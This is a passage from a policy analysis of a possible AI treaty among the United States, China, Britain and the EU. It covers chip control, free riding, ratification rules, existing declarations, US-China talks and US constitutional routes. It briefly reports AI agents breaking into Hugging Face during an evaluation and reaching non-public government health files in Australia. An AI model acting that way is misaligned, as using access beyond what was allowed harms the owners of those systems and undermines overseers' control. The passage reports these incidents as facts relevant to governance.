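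### Other kinds of leakage

A developer inside the four could undo the agreement without moving anything, by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once they are public, anyone with a small cluster can run and modify the model. Theft would have much the same effect. An agreement about training therefore also needs rules on publication and security. The publication rules would be especially hard on Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open-weight models.

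Developers are also learning to spread a training run across many small clusters, each of which an inspector might ignore. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for traffic between them, though he expects a skilled adversary could disguise that traffic.

Researchers can move to a country outside an agreement more easily than data centres can. In a post on what happens if only some countries join its proposed halt, MIRI argues that few researchers can advance the frontier, so even a handful of departures could greatly help an outside programme. Its draft agreement would bar the parties' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Enforcing this would be difficult if a researcher moved to a country that refused to hand them over.

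Even if no company moved, companies already outside the agreement would avoid its costs and could undercut competitors inside it. Those competitors would then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining.

The Gulf is the most likely place for new frontier-scale data centres outside the four. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the first advanced chips for its American-backed campus had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). But The National reported in October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed. Since Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March, the government has been redesigning the planned 5-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Chips in a large training run work best close together, so the change should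 make the campus less suitable for frontier training. It would also give inspectors more places to visit.

Leakage could end the treaty. Finke considers a case in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. He recommends letting parties withdraw at four months' notice if this happens, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. He thinks that without a withdrawal clause, a party might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal in rare cases when circumstances have changed fundamentally.

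### Staying ahead and controlling chips

Defenders of a small agreement can answer that frontier models will keep growing while outsiders try to catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, frontier runs would be about 70 times larger after three years. A country with 1,070 chips could then match today's best model but would be far behind the new ones.

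This answer works well for an agreement that lets models grow under supervision, especially if the stronger models help to defend against the weaker ones. It works poorly for a cap or a halt, because the treaty would stop the frontier from moving while algorithms kept improving elsewhere. Some dangers also do not depend on who is ahead, such as the danger that a weaker model can help someone design a pathogen.

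Control of the chip supply is the stronger defence. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave the few factories that make them than to find chips already sold. He would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspection, and limit sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so outsiders' stock would shrink if they could not replace it.

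Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite export controls. That would be enough for 23 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty might work better than export controls, since China would help enforce it. But export controls have come too late to stop runs that need only a few hundred chips.

The four could not control chip supply by themselves either. They would need Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory makers and Japan's suppliers of materials. Taiwan is the most difficult case, because China claims it as its territory and would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and think some special arrangement could be worked out. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's facilities even though the United Nations does not recognise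 Taiwan as a state.

### What is lost if one of the four stays out

An agreement without the United States would leave out most of what it is meant to regulate. Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is on US territory, and most of the leading developers are American. The other parties would also struggle to restrict chip supply without the country that designs most of the chips.

Strict limits also need China to take part. Its best models are only about half a year behind the best American ones, so no American government is likely to accept a halt that leaves China out. A lighter agreement, such as one to report serious accidents, could start without China and still be useful.

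The case for including Britain is weaker. Its share of compute is small, and its one frontier laboratory belongs to Google, which is subject to American law. Britain's main asset is the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. But Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that the institute's initial budget of £100 million over two years was less than major laboratories spend in a week. The institute's staff could also advise the members of an agreement that Britain had not joined. Britain could seriously damage an agreement only if it invited researchers to continue forbidden work in London, and they would still need chips.

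The European Union has more to offer. Its control over access to its market gives it influence over companies anywhere, and most major AI developers have agreed to follow its code of practice for general-purpose models. It has less influence over a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally. Other countries copied some of the EU's earlier regulation, but Chatham House finds that this "Brussels Effect" has yet to appear in AI, and that many potential imitators have turned to Washington or Beijing instead.

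The most advanced chipmaking depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so Europe can block it. An agreement that relied on limiting chip production would probably fail if outsiders could get those machines. This kind of agreement therefore needs Dutch cooperation, but it may not need the EU as a member, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. MIRI accordingly names the Netherlands, rather than the EU, as a key participant.

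Another reason to include Europe is what it could build if it stayed out. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Together these could do 17 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at once. The essay argues that countries outside the United States and China could develop frontier models jointly, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. That count overstates the talent these countries have, since it includes people who have left them to work in California. Still, if the United States and China halted development for a long time, Europe would be well placed to continue.

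The answer depends on the compute threshold. If only the largest runs matter, the United States and China are necessary and the other two are useful but not necessary. If runs of 10²⁶ FLOP matter, the EU becomes necessary, but so do Malaysia, the UAE and anyone else with enough chips. It is hard to find a threshold at which all four are necessary and together sufficient.

### Why countries join or stay out

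Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, where each country would like the others to pay for cleaner air. No world government can force a state to join, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) helped found this line of work. In the standard model, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of this research, reports that typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives.

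A small example with four identical countries shows why. Suppose each unit of restraint by any country gives each of the four a benefit of 1, and a country loses half the square of the number of units it contributes. A country acting alone contributes 1 unit, because any further restraint would lose it more than it gains. Countries in an agreement also count the benefit to their partners, so with four members each contributes 4. Each then gains 16 and loses 8, for a net benefit of 8.

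If one country leaves, the remaining three contribute 3 units each and the leaver contributes 1. The leaver receives 10, less 0.5 for its own contribution, which leaves it with 9.5, a gain of 1.5 from leaving. Each of the other three is left with 5.5, a loss of 2.5. The group of three is stable because a member would also have 5.5 if it left. Free riding therefore reduces this four-party agreement to three members.

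*A Theory of International Co-operation* finds that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to 200 or more. Treaties can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains are small. The main difficulty in that analysis is persuading states to join, which is harder than getting members to comply.

FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* says that cooperation among a few countries can bring significant gains, and it cites the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. That treaty, signed in 1911, ended most seal hunting at sea. In return, the United States and Russia, which controlled the main breeding islands, shared their sealskins with Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada), which had given up the most.

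When one country pollutes, the others' restraint still does some good, but one country that builds an uncontrollable AI system could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. A government that expects this would not want to free ride, because it would share in the disaster, but one that doubts the danger sees only the economic and military advantage of continuing development. Participation may therefore depend more on what governments believe about the risk than on how many governments are involved.

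Monitoring also adds a burden. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals who agree to hold back while each could try to break out in secret. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month and a breakout takes *w* months, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). More monitoring deters cheating, but above a certain level the burden is so great that a country would rather have no agreement. With the paper's baseline numbers, each country would accept monitoring that produces at most one finding every 18 months. Monitoring at that rate deters cheating only if a breakout takes at least about seven months. If better algorithms made a breakout faster than that, no level of monitoring would be both acceptable to the countries and sufficient to deter cheating.

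Proposals for AI treaties aim to overcome free riding by giving members something outsiders cannot have, such as the access to advanced chips that Belfield suggested. MIRI's proposal would give members access to shared computing clusters and ban imports of AI services from non-members. Scholefield and colleagues review similar ideas, including a joint research laboratory and a certification scheme under which members restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Such incentives could be strong for most countries because they need American or Chinese technology, but they do little to attract the United States and China, which already have it.

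### When the agreement should take effect

A treaty can also discourage free riding by entering into force only once a minimum number of countries have joined. No country then has to restrain itself while the others wait. When membership is just short of the minimum, each country still outside also knows that staying out could keep the treaty from taking effect. Three existing treaties show how much the choice of minimum matters.

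The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For it to take effect, UNEP's *Article 16* required ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the article allowed. No particular country had to ratify, but the protocol could not have taken effect if all the largest consumers had stayed out.

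The same rule would work badly for AI. The United States has about 72% of AI compute by location, so it would satisfy a two-thirds requirement by itself, and the treaty could take effect without China. To make China's roughly 10% essential, the requirement would have to be above 90%. The United States and China together would then fall short, so a group of smaller countries could keep the treaty from taking effect.

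The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only once the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it, which happened in 1970. France and China already had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. The treaty survived their absence partly because its main purpose was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it did not require the three powers whose ratification it needed to disarm by any date. An AI treaty could likewise require ratification by the United States and China and let Britain and the EU join later. But if it required the United States to hold back, it probably could not go 22 years without China.

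The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty shows what happens when too many states are essential. Adopted in 1996, it cannot take effect until all 44 states it names, each with nuclear reactors, have ratified it, and it is still not in force. The United States and China signed but did not ratify; India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most nuclear powers have still stopped testing, so a treaty can influence behaviour without being in force, but nobody has a legal right to the on-site inspections it provides for.

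An AI agreement that required all four to ratify would have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Requiring only the United States and China to ratify would avoid it, but it would give Britain and the EU less influence over the terms.

### The objection that four is too few

Countries outside the four could fairly ask who gave the four the right to decide. If advanced AI endangers everyone, as Finke and others believe, most of the world bears the risk without a vote. Three of the four are rich and Western. Adding Britain and the EU to an American and Chinese deal would do little to represent Africa, Latin America or most of Asia.

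Chatham House finds that many governments in the Global South care most about getting AI infrastructure, data and computing power, and they depend on the United States or China for the technology. To them, a club that controls chips in the name of safety may look like a cartel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn the same complaint for decades, because it allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member.

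Supporters of a small agreement reply that the alternative may be no agreement, or an empty one. Chatham House itself warns that the United Nations' search for consensus can reduce a text to whatever the least willing country will accept. And if the four limit only their own companies, other countries would be safer without giving anything up, and could join later if the treaty were open to them.

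That reply is persuasive for an agreement in which the four restrain themselves, but much less so for one that denies chips to others. MIRI's proposal would go further and allow sanctions, cyber operations and, in extreme cases, the destruction of hardware in countries that never signed and so would not have broken any promise.

The objection is practical as well as moral. The calculations above show that the four would need help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia and the Gulf states to control where chips go, and those governments have more reason to help if they have a say in the rules. Guaranteeing other countries access to computing power and a vote on future thresholds would make such an agreement fairer, but it would no longer be an agreement among only the four.

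## What have the four agreed so far, and does any of it bind them?

No treaty on AI binds any of the four today. They have signed several declarations, which are political promises, and three of them have signed a treaty that has not yet taken effect. The table shows where each stands on five of the main international documents since 2023.

| Document | United States | China | United Kingdom | European Union | Binding? |
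|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Did not sign | Signed, not ratified | Signed, ratified in May 2026 | Yes, but not yet in force |
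| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Commission president signed | No |

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the EU accepted that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to work together on understanding the risks. They set no limits on development and appointed nobody to check what developers do.

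At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU made more specific promises. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to make their safety tests compatible. They were most concerned about models that could evade human oversight or help people make chemical or biological weapons. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips, all signed, but China did not. The day before, a smaller group of leaders had issued their own declaration, again with the United States, Britain and the EU but without China.

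At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and the EU signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement is mainly about access to AI and its effects on work and the environment. It has little on the dangers of frontier models, so China's signature did not make up for the lack of one in Seoul. It also contains none of the risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

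### The call of September 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The signatories want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

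The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. More than two years after the Seoul summit, governments have not defined those thresholds.

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed, though news reports disagree about the number of countries. The 22 leaders who signed included Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission, probably by counting Finland twice. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported 20 countries, which matches the list of Singapore, the EU and 19 others in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

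The United Kingdom did not sign the call. Hindustan Times, Stanciuc and Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* all list it as absent, along with the United States, China and France. The call remains open, so Britain could have joined later, but there is no evidence that it did. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October, their statement mentioned the Canadian prime minister's signature but no British one, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Two months after the launch, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* still put the total at 22 leaders.

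Von der Leyen's signature does not mean that every EU government agrees. Germany, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Finland signed, but France, home of the EU's leading developer, did not.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part.

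Parties to the convention must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports that they must match their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm, and protect elections and democratic institutions. They must also require transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated. Each party must consider whether some uses need a ban, but can decide for itself.

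These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Parties must also address the risks from other companies, but they can choose between applying the convention's rules and taking other measures. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that the EU will apply the rules to companies through its AI Act and Norway will also apply them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. An American administration that ratified the convention could make the same choice as Ukraine.

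Article 3 of the convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's research exemption matters most for frontier AI, because it covers most of what happens before a developer releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the convention does cover tests like this one, which reach other people's computers. But the convention does not limit training, so even if all four joined, it would not restrict how powerful a model anyone could build.

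### Is the convention in force?

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. Five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, must first ratify it, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua, and the Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May. The convention also requires ratification by three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so none of those three ratifications had been made. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before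 February 2027.

CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes the EU as already a party to the convention, alongside individual member states. This is premature, since the convention is not in force and no state has ratified it.

The United States and Britain signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Britain belongs to the Council of Europe, so its ratification would count as one of the three. China cannot join yet. It took no part in the negotiations, so it needs an invitation, which the Council of Europe can issue only once the convention is in force and with the consent of every party.

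### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The two governments never held a second round.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' written accounts of the meeting described this in nearly the same words. The commitment was political and had no means of verification.

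Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, afterwards described "constructive exchanges" and said the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue to help AI serve human progress and the common good. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a narrower aim, according to World Journal. He wanted the two sides to agree on best practices that would keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors.

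This difference was typical of the summit. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the whole meeting. She found that the American side stressed practical deals, while the Chinese side stressed a doctrine for the relationship. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but she concluded that they meant different things by it.

Trade negotiators, rather than diplomats, took charge of the new dialogue. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that this was because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. It predicted that the talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. The first session took place within the trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Youth Online's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly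 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted in July that this would be the first such dialogue under Trump.

Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passages on AI. The next day Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published China's list of eight points in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

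Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Three days earlier the US government had announced its new licensing rule for chips in foreign data centres, and China had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* summarises China's official account of the meeting. In a television interview the following day, Bessent gave the main American account of what the two leaders had agreed about AI.

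| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (May) | Best practices to keep advanced models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments so that AI serves progress and the common good |
| Dialogue (September) | The two countries "established" it; next exchange by November | They agreed to establish it; next session in November |
| Subject of the dialogue (September) | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | Risks and benefits of "artificial intelligence" |
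| Incidents (September) | They agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must always take part, according to Bessent | No mention in The Straits Times' summary; AI should stay under human control |

The September texts are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but did not confirm that China would adopt the term. The difference has no practical effect as long as both sides mean AI in general. In a treaty, however, a party could claim that its existing models were not covered, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people.

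The two armed forces also agreed to sign, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing and handling crises. Xinhua lists this separately from the eight points and does not connect it with AI.

Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November. The Shenzhen reports by The Straits Times and Reuters do not mention one, so it is unclear whether the governments met that deadline. The Straits Times also says the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" an incident-notification mechanism. That is weaker than the September texts, in which they agreed to establish a channel, although the difference may be only the reporter's phrasing.

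### Did China confirm the understanding on military decisions?

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026) reports an interview in which Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then spoke of "major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch major operations without a human involved.

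The broad version of the rule could cover a drone choosing a target or a missile-defence system that has seconds to react. The narrow one might cover only the decision to begin an attack, which no government is likely to hand to a machine anyway.

China's account of the meeting does not confirm either version. In The Straits Times' summary, Beijing called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That fits what Bessent described, but Xi had used the same general language in Washington two months earlier, when nobody reported an agreement on military decisions.

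Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things their officials leave out of public summaries. But the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons remains the firmer commitment, because China put it in writing.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Some commentators have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

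Experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

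A recent case shows why the choice matters. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found that it had not accessed any sensitive personal data. If an American agent reached similar files at a Chinese ministry, Triolo's trigger would require a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not.

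Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could gain from reporting an accident quickly, because the other side might otherwise mistake it for an attack. It has no reason to report an attack it ordered. The channel is therefore likely to be most useful for accidents, provided the other government believes the explanation.

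The published texts also don't specify who would answer a call. Trade negotiators run the dialogue, but they are poorly placed to judge a cyberattack in progress. Triolo thinks the work would need dedicated technical staff, who could be based in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

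Neither text requires anyone to report anything. The American-Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents is a stronger model. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI version would also depend on companies, since they are usually the first to know when a model misbehaves. Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. Without such rules, even an honest government could have little to report.

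Going further has some support in China. Li Yan (2026), in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, proposes that the United States and China set up a system for risk warnings and incident notification and agree on red lines for dangerous behaviour. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at a state think tank, so the idea is probably acceptable to at least part of the Chinese government, but it is not official policy. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate.

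### The United Nations and the G20

The United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, dpa-AFX reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of access to markets. Laws to that effect could put more pressure on developers than the declarations in the table do, because a company that refused would lose customers.

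The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December. According to Biometric Update, the plenary is meant to build political support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Neither meeting can impose obligations on the four. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and one by China, but such resolutions are recommendations.

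On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which could bind states. He suggested modelling technical standards on the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and verification on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. The proposal does not settle whether one country would accept another's safety tests, or whether an international body could enforce the rules.

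The United States is unlikely to support a strong UN body. The day after the September call launched, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reports.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they will probably take up the tariff cuts and trade truce they left unfinished in Shenzhen. Reports up to early December mention no planned agreement on AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement.

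### Who is bound to what

The European Union is the only one of the four to have signed all five documents in the table and the only one to have ratified a treaty on AI. If that treaty takes effect, the EU will owe legal duties to the other parties, though it plans to meet many of those duties through the AI Act, which it has already passed.

The United States and Britain made the same choice on all five documents. Both signed the AI convention, so they must avoid defeating its purpose. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, which contains this rule, but has generally accepted the rule as customary law. The duty has little effect on frontier developers because the AI convention exempts most research before release.

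China has signed two declarations on AI but no AI treaty. Its commitments to the United States are political promises to keep talking, set up an incident channel and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have about 82% of the AI computing power installed since 2022, and neither has a treaty obligation to the other to limit, inspect or report what its developers do with it.

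## What would it take to bind the United States?

Only the president can negotiate for the United States, so no agreement can bind it while he refuses. Once he accepts a text, the approval he needs at home depends on which of three legal routes he takes.

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does. They reserve it for agreements that the Senate has approved, and call other binding agreements executive agreements (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress). Both kinds give other governments the same legal claim against the United States.

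### The three routes

Article II of the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty unless he accepts them. Some conditions only record how the Senate interprets a clause, but the other parties must also accept any that change the United States' obligations.

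A congressional-executive agreement needs simple majorities in both houses, like an ordinary bill, although opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 supporters. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 with 61 votes, too few for an Article II treaty. Congress has also used this route for arms control, approving the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers by joint resolution in 1972.

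A sole executive agreement needs no vote, because it rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Jimmy Carter used one in 1981 to free American hostages in Iran. The State Department must still report such agreements to Congress with "a precise citation of legal authority", according to Brookings (2020), though it can send classified agreements to the foreign affairs committees in secret.

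| | Article II treaty | Congressional-executive agreement | Sole executive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two-thirds of senators present | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators | The president alone |
| Power to change domestic law | Direct in some cases, otherwise through a statute | Through the statute that approves it | Very little, outside areas such as settling claims |
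| Leaving | Presidents have withdrawn alone | The president may be able to withdraw, but the statute stays until Congress repeals it | Any president can withdraw |

The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew thirty years later on six months' notice, without asking the Senate. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a president may withdraw from a treaty alone. Executive agreements are even less durable. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a vote in Congress, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

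A statute would give other countries more security, because if a later president abandoned the agreement, American developers would still have to obey the statute until Congress repealed it. Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal from the agreement. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law. Some legal scholars would use congressional-executive agreements in place of nearly all treaties, partly because the House gets a vote.

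The president could not make every AI agreement alone. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, he needs a treaty or legislation for any agreement that limits American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. A limit on military AI would probably fall under the act. A cap on commercial training runs is harder to classify, because the same model can write advertisements and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

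### Why most duties would need a statute

The leading case on treaties in American courts is the Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004, the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their consular rights. It also ruled that American courts had to review their convictions. President Bush told state courts to comply. José Medellín, one of the 51, then asked a Texas court to reconsider his death sentence.

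The Supreme Court ruled against Medellín. It accepted that the United States had an international obligation, but held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys that it should apply directly and the United States ratifies it on that basis. Under the UN Charter, a member state "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read this as a promise that governments would act later, which judges could not enforce. The president could not turn the obligation into domestic law on his own either, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

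An AI treaty would probably contain many promises of the same kind. Suppose each party agreed to "prevent unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP". Without a statute, the United States would have no licensing office, no application process and no penalty for developers who trained without a license. The drafters could try to make the treaty apply directly, but American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime or spend public money by itself.

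The statute also has to be clear. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention because she put irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. The majority held that Congress had not clearly said that the law covered a local assault of this kind, and three justices would have held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to cover it.

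Unlike Bond, frontier developers buy chips from abroad and sell services in every state, so Congress could regulate them under its ordinary power over commerce without relying on a treaty. *Bond* would matter more if the threshold were lowered enough for the law to cover a university laboratory with a few hundred chips.

### What developers could challenge in court

Neither a treaty nor a statute can override the Constitution. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that an agreement limiting what AI systems can do might also limit speech, which the First Amendment protects.

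The strength of a First Amendment challenge depends on the rule. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects software source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that it also protects a model's weights, although nobody can read billions of numbers the way they read code. A ban on publishing open-weight models would therefore be the easiest rule to challenge. The government could more easily defend a cap on training compute, because it restricts what a company does with its machines.

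Developers could also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property. Courts rarely treat a rule as a taking merely because it makes property less valuable, and the owner of a data centre could still use the chips for permitted work. An order to destroy chips would be much harder to defend without payment. Inspections could also lead to claims, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and a frontier developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. But if a claim succeeded, the government would usually have to pay, which might make an agreement very expensive without making it illegal.

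### What existing powers can do

*Medellin* left the president free to carry out a treaty with powers he already has, and some of these are strong.

Export controls are the most powerful tool. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports in its newsletter *What does global governance of AI look like?* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

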